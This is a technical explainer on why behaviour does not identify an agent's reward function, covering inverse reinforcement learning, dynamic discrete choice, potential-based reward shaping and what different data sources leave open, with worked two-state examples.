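# Why behaviour and values do not fix an agent's goals: the non-identifiability of rewards and planners

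## Rewards, planners, dynamics and what it means to identify a goal

An agent's goals are non-identifiable when several different goals predict the same behaviour, so nobody can tell from the behaviour alone which goal the agent has. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. The problem arises whenever people infer preferences from choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that have worked on it separately. Econometricians infer what car buyers want to forecast how a new tax would change their purchases. Machine learning researchers infer what a human demonstrator wants to train a robot for a task, such as cleaning a table, whose goal nobody knows how to write as a formula.

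A driver passes a petrol station with her tank nearly empty. She may dislike the price so much that she would rather risk running dry. She may want petrol but believe, wrongly, that there is a cheaper station round the next bend. Or she may want petrol, know that no other station is near, and drive past because she is deep in conversation. A want, a belief or a lapse of attention could each explain what she did, and so could a mixture, such as mild dislike of the price and mild optimism about finding a cheaper station. Seeing her do the same every week would not show which explanation is right, because a habit of inattention predicts that behaviour as well as a settled dislike does. The explanations predict different behaviour only when something changes. For example, if she hears that the next station has closed, she will turn round if she was counting on finding cheaper petrol there, but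 carry on if she hates the price.

### The parts of the model

The formal theory has a separate term for each of these explanations. The driver's reward function is what she wants, her model of the dynamics is what she believes about the road, and her planner is how she gets from the two to an action, including any lapses.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with a finite set of states s (the situations the agent can be in) and a finite set of actions a. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) are the probabilities that action a leads from state s to each possible next state s′. They depend only on the current state and action. The agent's beliefs about the dynamics may be wrong.

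A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each state and action, measuring how much the agent wants to take that action in that state for its own sake. Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state; averaging over next states turns their version into r(s,a). With a discount γ between 0 and 1, a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as one now. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, which completely describes the agent's behaviour.

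The value function Vπ(s) is the expected discounted sum of future reward for an agent that starts in s and follows π. Writing r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards at successive steps:

Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The corresponding quantity for a state and a first action is Q. It adds the reward for that action to the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Qπ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Vπ(s′), with the sum running over next states s′

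Vπ(s) is then the average of Qπ(s,a) over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. The advantage is the difference between the two:

Aπ(s,a) = Qπ(s,a) − Vπ(s)

It measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state.

Much of the ambiguity comes from the difference between reward and value, which are easy to confuse. Almost everyone dislikes the act of paying for petrol, so its reward is negative, but its value can still be high because of what it leads to. Someone who watches a driver fill up can tell that filling up had a higher value for her than not doing so, but this doesn't show how much of that value came from the act itself and how much from its expected consequences.

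### Three standard planners

A planner is a function p that turns a reward function into a policy, π = p(r), and includes all of the agent's rationality and biases. It also depends on a discount and on the dynamics the agent believes in. Almost all the theory uses one of three planners.

An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest achievable Q. A star marks such an agent's values. V⋆(s) is the largest Q⋆(s,a) over all actions a, and A⋆(s,a) is zero for the best actions and negative for the rest.

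A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. Its probabilities are a softmax of the optimal advantage, meaning that it exponentiates each advantage and scales the results to sum to one:

π(a|s) = exp(βA⋆(s,a)) / Σ exp(βA⋆(s,a′))

The inverse temperature β sets how sharply the agent responds to differences in value. When β is near zero, the agent chooses almost at random, and as β grows, its choices approach those of an optimal agent. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this choice rule to the field in 2007, in a method that computes a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions.

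A soft-optimal agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is 1/β times the entropy of its action probabilities, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows in a few lines why a softmax comes out of this. Take β = 1. In state s the agent picks probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a)Q(s,a) + H(q), subject to their summing to one. The first-order condition makes log q(a) equal to Q(s,a) plus a constant, so q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). The maximum itself equals log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), a smoothed version of the largest Q. Putting that smoothed maximum where the optimal agent has an ordinary one gives, for any β, the soft Q-function:

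Qsoft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) · (1/β) log Σ exp(βQsoft(s′,a′))

Both noisy agents therefore apply a softmax, but to different scores. The Boltzmann-rational agent scores each action as if it will behave perfectly from the next step onwards, even though its later choices will also be random. The soft-optimal agent's scores account for its later randomness and the bonus that comes with it. This is why Rawat and Rust describe the first model as treating random choice as optimisation error, and regard only the second as internally consistent.

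### A two-state example

We can show all of this in numbers with a world that has two states, s0 and s1, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always do what their names suggest. The discount is 0.5. The agent gets a reward of 1 for staying in s1 and 0 for everything else.

An optimal agent in s1 stays there forever and collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so V⋆(s1) = 2. In s0 neither action gives an immediate reward. The optimal agent switches to s1, whose value of 2 is discounted by half, so V⋆(s0) = 1. The Q-values in s0 are therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for staying and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for switching. In s1 they are 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for staying and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for switching. The last three columns give the probability that each kind of agent takes each action, with β = 1 for the two noisy agents.

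| State | Action | Reward | Q⋆ | A⋆ | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | stay | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.414 |
| s0 | switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.586 |
| s1 | stay | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.818 | 0.794 |
| s1 | switch | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.206 |

The soft-optimal agent is the less decisive of the two noisy agents. Its soft values for s0 and s1 are about 1.76 and 2.46, a gap of 0.70, compared with 1 for the optimal values. The gap is smaller partly because the agent sometimes leaves s1 later and misses some of the reward there, and partly because the entropy bonus is larger in s0, where the choice is closer to even.

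The soft-optimal column has a second interpretation, which econometricians reached first. Suppose the agent never chooses at random. At every step, each action carries a small extra payoff that the agent can see and the observer cannot, and the agent takes whichever action is best with the extra included. Kang proves that if these hidden payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with mean zero and unit scale, the policy is identical to the soft-optimal one with β = 1. So when the agent in s1 switches, as it does about 21 times in 100, in one model it does so because it likes randomness, and in the other because it is responding sensibly to something the observer cannot see. An observer cannot distinguish these explanations from any record of states and actions. The Boltzmann-rational model would add a third explanation, that the switch is a mistake. The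 reward function is the same in both of Kang's models, but somebody who wanted to help the agent would need to know whether it was right to make its unusual choices.

### What unlimited data can settle

Kang's two models are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict the same data however much is collected. Identifiability always concerns whether different models are equivalent in this way. Skalse and colleagues formalise this by treating a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data an observer would have in the limit of unlimited data. If r is the true reward and a different reward r′ has f(r′) = f(r), no amount of data from that source can rule out r′. The reward is identifiable if no such r′ exists, and partially identifiable if unlimited data narrow it to a set of candidates but not to one.

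Having too little data is a different problem from non-identifiability, because collecting more data solves it. Suppose an observer knows the reward in the two-state example and knows that β = 1, and wants to find out which of the two noisy planners the agent has. The two planners switch in s0 with probabilities 0.622 and 0.586. After 100 visits to s0, the observer's estimate of the agent's switching probability has a standard error of about 0.05, which is too large to tell the planners apart. After a million visits, the standard error falls to about 0.0005, which is small enough to identify the planner.

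Now suppose the observer knows that the agent is Boltzmann-rational but doesn't know its β or the size of its reward. An agent with a reward of 2 for staying in s1 and β = 0.5 has advantages twice as large as those of the agent in the table, but responds to them half as strongly. These differences cancel out, so the two agents have exactly the same policy, and the observer can't tell them apart no matter how many of their choices it observes.

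Large datasets therefore help with only one of the two problems. The largest published application of these methods that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, which has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million recorded trips. More trips would reduce the model's sampling error, but they would not distinguish between two reward functions that predict the same routes.

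Counting free parameters gives a rough idea of the size of the ambiguity. In the two-state example, a policy has 2, because the probability of staying in each state fixes the probability of switching. A reward function has 4, one for each state-action pair. The dynamics also have 4, because each pair has a probability of leading to s0, which fixes the probability of leading to s1. The discount adds 1, so an observer who knows the complete policy has to recover 9 parameters from 2. With |S| states and |A| actions, the policy has |S|(|A|−1) free parameters, while the reward, dynamics and discount together have |S||A| + |S||A|(|S|−1) + 1. For ten states and four actions, the policy has 30 and the other three together have 401.

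Published counts differ from this one because authors normalise differently. Rawat and Rust's formula, 1 + |S|(|A|−1) + |S|²|A|, gives 11 in the two-state example. They count only 2 rewards because they fix one action's reward in each state in advance, and they count all 8 transition probabilities without deducting the 4 that the others determine. The policy has 2 free numbers in both counts.

A soft-optimal agent's policy changes continuously with the nine numbers, and any continuous function from nine dimensions to two sends some distinct points to the same place. Counting dimensions therefore proves that ambiguity exists, but doesn't show which combinations of numbers give the same policy. The ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the dynamics and the discount exactly. Four unknown rewards then determine only two probabilities, and the surplus of one number per state corresponds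 to a family of changes to the reward, known as potential shaping, that leave the policy unchanged. Not knowing the planner adds more ambiguity. An unknown β adds a tenth number, while a planner about which the observer assumes nothing adds an entire unknown function, which is the case the no-free-lunch theorem covers.

### Where the problem came from

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward to a policy. Skalse and colleagues trace the idea to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, Russell observed in that paper that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Ng and Russell presented the first algorithms two years later in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement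 Learning* (2000). Rawat and Rust report that they intended them for modelling how humans and animals learn and for building artificial agents that learn from an expert to do well in a domain.

Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, as Martin points out in lecture slides on their method, and it also includes every other constant reward. If every action in the two-state example earned 1, every Q-value would be 2, and an agent that switched forever would be as optimal as one that stayed. A constant reward is therefore consistent with any policy. To choose among the rewards in the set, Ng and Russell preferred one under which the observed policy does better than the alternatives by a wide margin. But nothing in the behaviour shows that the agent's own reward has such a margin.

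The constant reward is easier to rule out when the agent is noisy. Under this reward, both noisy agents in the two-state example would choose each action half the time, and a few dozen observations in s1 would count heavily against that. An optimal agent's choices show only which action is best, but a noisy agent's choices also show how much worse the other action is, because the agent takes an action less often the worse it is.

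Econometricians had been working with noisy agents of this sort since 1987, when John Rust, later a co-author of the 2026 survey, extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to sequences of choices. The application was the replacement of bus engines, and the field took the name dynamic discrete choice. In 1993 Hotz and Miller published a shortcut that also shows exactly what behaviour reveals. For a soft-optimal agent with β = 1,

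log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = Qsoft(s,a) − Qsoft(s,a′)

In s0 of the example, the left-hand side is log(0.586/0.414), so switching is worth about 0.35 more than staying. The observer learns one such difference in each state, but not the level of the Q-values. These two differences carry the same information as the policy's two free numbers. Rawat and Rust list Hotz and Miller's paper and a 1994 paper by Rust among those that showed that the structure behind a policy cannot be recovered without further restrictions, so economists had the negative result a few years before computer scientists encountered it under another name.

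Questions about unlimited data are best answered by proof, since experiments can collect only finite data. A theorem can establish that no amount of data will distinguish two explanations, or that a given assumption leaves only one possible, but it applies only where its assumptions about the planner hold. With simulated agents, researchers choose the reward, so they can compare it with the inferred one and measure how much error a wrong assumption causes in practice. The true rewards of people and animals are unknown, but studies of them can test whether a model predicts new choices, and whether two models that predict equally well imply different goals for the same subject. With a trained neural network, researchers know the training reward and can inspect the network's internals, but whether the network learned to pursue that reward is part of what they are trying to find out.

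## Different rewards, same policy: proofs for a known planner

Even if an observer knows an agent's planner, dynamics, discount and exact policy, many rewards are consistent with that policy. The best-known family of these rewards came from work on how to train agents faster.

Agents learn slowly when reward is rare or comes long after the actions that earned it, so engineers add extra rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that do this or something similar. The extra rewards can backfire. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

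Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example of the mistake. An agent moves along a row of states towards a goal worth 100. It loses 1 for every step and earns a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back then gain 1 in total, so an agent that does not discount the future does better by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If each backward step also carries a penalty of 3, the round trip loses 2, and the agent no longer gains by repeating it.

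### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this repair in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential. Then add to the reward for each transition the discounted potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the reward R depends only on states and actions, the term added to form R′ is averaged over next states, giving γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). By the theorem, R and R′ have the same optimal policies for any potential Φ and any dynamics.

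To prove it, follow the agent along any path and write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ for the potentials of the states it visits in turn. The added terms, discounted, come to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

The γΦ₁ in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ₁ from the second, the γ²Φ₂ in the second cancels the −γ²Φ₂ from the third, and so on. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. After n steps only γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀ remains, and γⁿΦₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore changes the total reward along every path by −Φ₀, which depends on where the agent starts and on nothing it does afterwards. Averaging over paths gives, for every policy π,

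V′π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s)

Q′π(s,a) = Qπ(s,a) − Φ(s)

Within a state, every action's Q falls by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions, the gaps between their Q-values and their advantages all stay the same. The equations hold for every policy, not just the best one, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, as Klassen points out.

The slides also contain a proof without infinite sums, which is useful because it carries over to noisy agents. The optimal Q-values are the only solution of

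Q⋆(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[max Q⋆(s′,a′)]

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γE[Φ(s′)] on the right:

Q⋆(s,a) − Φ(s) = {r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)} + γE[max (Q⋆(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

The expression in curly brackets is the shaped reward, so Q⋆ − Φ solves the equation for the shaped problem and must be its optimal Q-function. The proof uses only one property of the maximum, which is that adding c to every score raises the maximum by c. The smoothed maximum log Σ exp also has this property, and Kang uses it to prove that shaping leaves a soft-optimal agent's policy unchanged. A Boltzmann-rational agent's policy is unchanged too, because it depends only on the optimal advantages, which shaping does not change. Each of the three standard planners therefore produces the same policy under R and R′.

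### Why no other bonus is safe in every environment

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates exactly. If a bonus F(s,a,s′) does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then there are some dynamics and some reward R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, but the converse only covers added bonuses.

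The converse holds when the discount is below 1, and the argument is short. Suppose first that F differs between two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state. In an environment where both actions always lead there, the choice between them affects only the immediate reward. If R is slightly higher for one action and F is higher for the other by a larger margin, adding the bonus F reverses the agent's choice.

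Now suppose F depends only on the two states. Pick any state z. From a state s the agent could go straight to z and remain there, or go to s′ first, then to z, and remain there. Call the discounted total of F along the direct route −Φ(s). The total along the detour is F(s,s′) − γΦ(s′). If the two totals were equal for every s and s′, then F(s,s′) would equal γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and F would be potential shaping after all. So when F is not potential shaping, some detour has a different total from the direct route. Build an environment in which the agent chooses between those two routes, and let R slightly favour the one with the lower total. Adding F then makes the other route better. (Detours that return to s need a little more care, because the agent faces the same choice again, but the result is the same.)

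In the two-state example, no potential can produce a bonus for switching from s0 to s1 and nothing for every other transition. If this bonus is 1, the policy happens not to change, because the agent still goes to s1 and stays. If it is 4, the agent does better to keep leaving s1 and earning the bonus again, because starting in s1, switching forever is worth 2.67 and staying forever is worth 2. To give a bonus of 4 for the switch without changing the policy, a designer could set Φ(s0) = 0 and Φ(s1) = 8. The agent then loses 8 whenever it leaves s1 and 4 for each step it stays there. At a discount of 0.5, a penalty of 8 one step after the bonus cancels it exactly.

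Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that potential shaping is still the only safe bonus when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, for example that a robot on a grid cannot jump diagonally, but knows nothing else about the dynamics. The result requires that whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. Their proof adapts the idea of a conservative force from physics, for which the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. They call a reward conservative if every infinite path from the same state has the same discounted total, and they show that the conservative rewards are exactly those that a bounded potential generates.

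### Scoring means as if they were ends

Since any function of states can serve as the potential, the agent's own optimal value function V⋆ can. The shaped reward is then

r(s,a) + γE[V⋆(s′)] − V⋆(s) = Q⋆(s,a) − V⋆(s) = A⋆(s,a)

so the advantages have become the reward. In the two-state example V⋆(s0) = 1 and V⋆(s1) = 2, and the calculation is:

| State | Action | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
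|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | stay | 0 | 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| s0 | switch | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| s1 | stay | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| s1 | switch | 0 | 0.5 × 1 − 2 = −1.5 | −1.5 |

The two rewards lead to the same choices but describe very different goals. An agent with the original reward wants only to stay in s1, and switches in s0 because that leads there. An agent with the shaped reward gets nothing from staying in s1. It dislikes staying in s0, and dislikes leaving s1 even more, as things bad in themselves, so the shaped reward scores means as if they were ends.

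The new value function is zero everywhere, so an agent with the shaped reward can behave optimally without planning, by taking whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Engineers want this property. Klassen describes a grid world from the 1999 paper in which each step has a reward of -1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The designers estimated the value of each square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and used this as the potential. According to the paper's abstract, potentials of this kind can cut learning time substantially. An observer who later watched the trained agent could not tell whether its designers had shaped its reward.

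### Soft-optimal agents and the log-policy reward

The shaping theorem guarantees that every shaped version of the true reward fits the policy, but it doesn't rule out other rewards. If the agent is soft-optimal and the reward depends only on the state and action, no other rewards fit.

Take β = 1 and write V(s) for the soft value log Σ exp(Q(s,a)). The softmax rule is then π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), so log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The soft Q-function is also r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. Putting the two together and solving for the reward,

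r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

An observer who knows the policy, the dynamics and the discount can compute everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the policy gives no information about V whatsoever. Choose any function v of states, put it into the formula in place of V, and call the result r. To check that an agent with this reward has policy π, try Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). Its soft value is

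log Σ exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)) = v(s) + log Σ π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities sum to one. The formula for r then gives r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] = log π(a|s) + v(s), which is Q(s,a) again. So Q solves the soft Bellman equation, the equation has only one solution, and the softmax of Q is π. In the two-state example the observer is free to choose v(s0) and v(s1), which accounts for the two surplus numbers in the earlier count of four rewards against two probabilities.

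The same formula shows that shaping is the only ambiguity. If two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy, then subtracting one formula from the other cancels log π(a|s) and leaves

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ = V₂ − V₁

Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, nearly two decades before Cao and colleagues stated it for agents with an entropy bonus. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends such identifiability results to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as positions and speeds, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Skalse and colleagues proved that the same ambiguity remains for a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β. An observer can compute the optimal advantages A⋆ from the agent's policy, and the reward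 is A⋆(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for some function v that the observer cannot determine.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s). The logarithm of a soft-optimal agent's policy is therefore always a reward function that explains its behaviour. For the agent in the two-state example, this reward is −0.88 for staying and −0.53 for switching in s0, and −0.23 for staying and −1.58 for switching in s1. All four rewards are negative, but the soft value of both states is zero because the average reward under the policy in each state is exactly minus the policy's entropy, and the entropy bonus cancels it.

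Therefore, any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. A person who acts from habit, or who decides by rolling a weighted die, is soft-optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of her own choice probabilities. So behaviour in one environment can refute the assumption that an agent is soft-optimal only if the observer also restricts what the reward may be.

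Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to recorded actions, without trying to find a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared it with a standard form of IRL, which looks for a reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable score. When the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies, the two methods are equivalent, even on finite data. An IRL algorithm with that much freedom in its choice of rewards can copy the expert without providing any information about its goals beyond what the copied policy already contains.

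But the log-policy reward preserves some facts about what the agent wants. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use it to measure how much better one policy is than another by the agent's own standards. Shaping changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so it cancels out when two policies are compared. Starting in s1 with the true reward, staying forever is worth 2 and switching forever is worth 0. With the log-policy reward, they are worth −0.46 and −2.46. The difference is 2 under both rewards, so an economist who wants only that difference does not need the true reward. The comparison is reliable only while the dynamics stay the same.

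### Strictly optimal agents

A strictly optimal agent leaves more open than a noisy one, because its choices do not show how much worse the other actions are. Skalse and colleagues describe the resulting set of rewards with what they call optimality-preserving transformations. A reward r₂ belongs to the set if there is some function Ψ of states for which

r₂(s,a) + γE[Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is one of the agent's best. Ψ is the value function of the new reward. The condition amounts to Bellman's equation for an optimal agent: no action is worth more than the state's value, and the best actions are worth exactly that.

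A rearrangement makes the comparison with noisy agents easier:

r₂(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] − k(s,a)

Here k(s,a) is zero for the best actions and can be any positive number for the others. The observer can choose Ψ freely, as with a noisy agent, and can also choose the penalty k(s,a) for each inferior action. In the two-state example, the two values of Ψ and the two penalties give four free numbers, as many as there are reward values. An optimal agent's policy therefore only rules out some regions of the four-dimensional space of rewards, whereas a noisy agent's policy confines the reward to a two-dimensional surface in that space.

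For example, suppose an agent gets 1 for switching in s0, 1 for staying in s1, and 0 for the other two actions. The original agent's policy earns this new agent 1 at every step, which is the most any policy could earn, so the two agents have the same optimal policy. But the new agent values moving to s1 as much as staying there. Its reward cannot be a shaped version of the original, because shaping preserves advantages, and the inferior actions now have an advantage of −1 in both states, compared with −0.5 in s0 and −1.5 in s1 originally. It cannot be a rescaling of the original either, with or without shaping, because rescaling would keep the ratio of one to three. An observer could never distinguish the two rewards by watching optimal agents, but could do so by watching Boltzmann-rational agents with β = 1. The new agent would choose the inferior action 27% of the time in each state, while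 the original would choose it 38% of the time in s0 and 18% in s1.

The reward function in this example rewards whatever the agent does. Cao and colleagues mention reward functions of this kind and allow any positive reward for the best action in each state, with zero for the rest. This condition is too loose, because the positive rewards cannot be very unequal. If the reward were 4 for switching in s0 and 1 for staying in s1, the agent would do better to switch forever, as it did when the designer offered the bonus of 4.

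Ties between actions enlarge the set further. Skalse and colleagues prove their theorem for an agent that takes each of its best actions with positive probability, so any action it never takes must be worse. If the agent might be choosing only one of several equally good actions, the observer can no longer assume that k is positive for the actions it doesn't take. The penalties may then all be zero, as they are for the constant reward.

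Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that only potential shaping preserves optimal policies whatever the environment and the original reward. This is consistent with the results above, because an observer with one optimal agent in one known environment is asking only which rewards fit that agent's choices there, and far more rewards do than potential shaping can produce.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

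The results so far treat the reward as a function of the state and action. If it also depends on the next state, as in R(s,a,s′), there is one more kind of ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. It is any change to the reward that keeps E[R(s,a,s′)], the average over possible next states, the same for every state and action. Q-values depend on the reward only through this average, so such a change does not affect them or the policies of the three planners.

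Suppose that switching in s0 worked only half the time. An agent that gets 0 whether or not it works would make the same choices as one that gets 10 when it works and −10 when it fails, because both expect 0 from the attempt. Leaving aside what happens afterwards, only the second agent cares whether the switch works. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for both kinds of noisy agent, S′-redistribution and potential shaping together account for all of the ambiguity.

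S′-redistribution also covers rewards for transitions that cannot happen. In the example, staying in s0 never takes the agent to s1, so R(s0, stay, s1) has no effect on the average. An observer could set it to a million or minus a million and still predict every choice the agent makes, as long as the dynamics don't change.

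## How much each kind of data leaves open, and when it matters

Someone who wants a robot to repeat a demonstrator's work in the same kitchen does not need to know which of several equivalent rewards the demonstrator has, because the same actions are best under all of them. In a different kitchen, the best actions may depend on which reward is right. Whether ambiguity does harm therefore depends on what the observer will do with the inferred reward. The data also affect how much ambiguity there is, since people can demonstrate behaviour, score it or rank it.

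Skalse and colleagues put both questions in the same form. A data source f sorts rewards into classes, each made up of rewards that produce the same data. A use is a function g from rewards to whatever the observer wants to compute, such as an optimal policy, and it sorts the rewards into classes of its own. The source suffices for the use if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

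Each of the source's classes then lies entirely within one of the use's classes. If one of the source's classes overlaps two of the use's classes, an observer with unlimited data may still choose a reward that gives the wrong answer.

Suppose we want to use a reward to find the best actions in each state of the two-state example. Each state has three possible answers (stay, switch, or both equally good), so we can sort all rewards into nine classes by which actions they make best. Sorting them instead by the policy a soft-optimal agent would follow gives infinitely many smaller classes, each contained in one of the nine.

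The same test can compare two sources of data, and it implies that information lost at one step of a calculation can't be recovered later. For example, an agent's policy is a function of its Q-values, so the policy leaves open everything the Q-values leave open, and possibly more.

### What each source leaves open

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for rewards that may depend on the next state, assuming unlimited data and known dynamics and discount factor. A trajectory is an infinite sequence of states and actions from a starting state, and a fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a trajectory or fragment.

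| Data source | What it leaves open | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function | S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping | Yes |
| Optimal policy that takes every best action | Every optimality-preserving transformation | Yes |
| Returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
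| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions; the scale of the reward and, in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not in every environment |
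| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | As for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, plus the scale of the reward | Yes |

Shaping changes a trajectory's return by minus the potential of its first state, so knowing the returns restricts which potentials are possible. If every trajectory in the two-state example starts in s0, Φ(s0) must be zero but Φ(s1) can take any value. If some trajectories start in s0 and others in s1, both potentials must be zero, and the returns determine the reward of every possible transition.

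The policy rows assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. Someone watching a noisy agent eventually learns this for every state the agent can reach, because the agent takes each action some of the time. An optimal agent that starts in s1 stays there forever, so its trajectories show only that going to s0 is not worth it, not what the agent would do there.

An observer can learn more by combining some kinds of data than by using either alone. Q-values depend only on the average reward of an attempt, so they cannot show how much of that reward depends on success. The returns of individual trajectories can, because they reflect what happened on each attempt. Q-values still add information, because they resolve all the ambiguity from potential shaping, including some that remains when only returns are known.

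### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones

It may seem odd that a labeller who makes mistakes is more informative than one who does not. The reason is that her mistakes have a pattern. In the noisy rows of the table, she prefers a fragment with return G₂ to one with return G₁ with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

so she errs more often when the returns are close. An observer can ask her to compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If she prefers the step with probability p, its reward is (1/β) log(p/(1−p)). With β = 1, she prefers staying in s1 to nothing 73.1% of the time, and log(0.731/0.269) is 1, the true reward. A labeller who never erred would prefer the step every time, whether its reward was 1 or 10.

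When outcomes are uncertain, the order of the rewards is not enough to determine the best choice. Suppose an agent chooses once, with no later rewards, between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 1.5 instead of 3, every noiseless comparison between two of the rewards would come out the same way, since 1.5 is still more than 1 and 1 more than 0. But the gamble would be worth only 0.75, and the agent should refuse it.

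Choices between lotteries provide the missing information without any noise. A labeller who prefers the gamble to the sure reward shows that the prize is worth more than twice the sure reward. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that these choices determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. Skalse and colleagues show that, for returns, moving the zero point corresponds to shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changing the unit corresponds to rescaling the reward.

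The advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the noise model being right. If the labeller picks the worse fragment 10% of the time however large the difference, the observer learns only the order of the rewards. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too. The shape of the curve also matters. If her true curve is the softmax but the observer assumes that her errors follow a normal distribution, the observer would conclude from her choices between each step and nothing that a step worth 3 is worth about 2.7 times as much as a step worth 1, instead of 3 times. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that economists face this problem twice, because they assume a noise distribution when they estimate the rewards and use it again to predict behaviour under new conditions. The softmax model also assumes that labellers judge a fragment by the rewards in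 it, and not by what they expect to happen next.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Most of this ambiguity does not matter if the reward will be used in the same environment the data came from. All but one of the sources in the table are enough to compute an optimal policy there. For example, suppose an engineer infers the log-policy reward from a soft-optimal demonstrator. That reward is not what the demonstrator wants, but a robot that maximises it will score as high on the demonstrator's true reward as any robot could.

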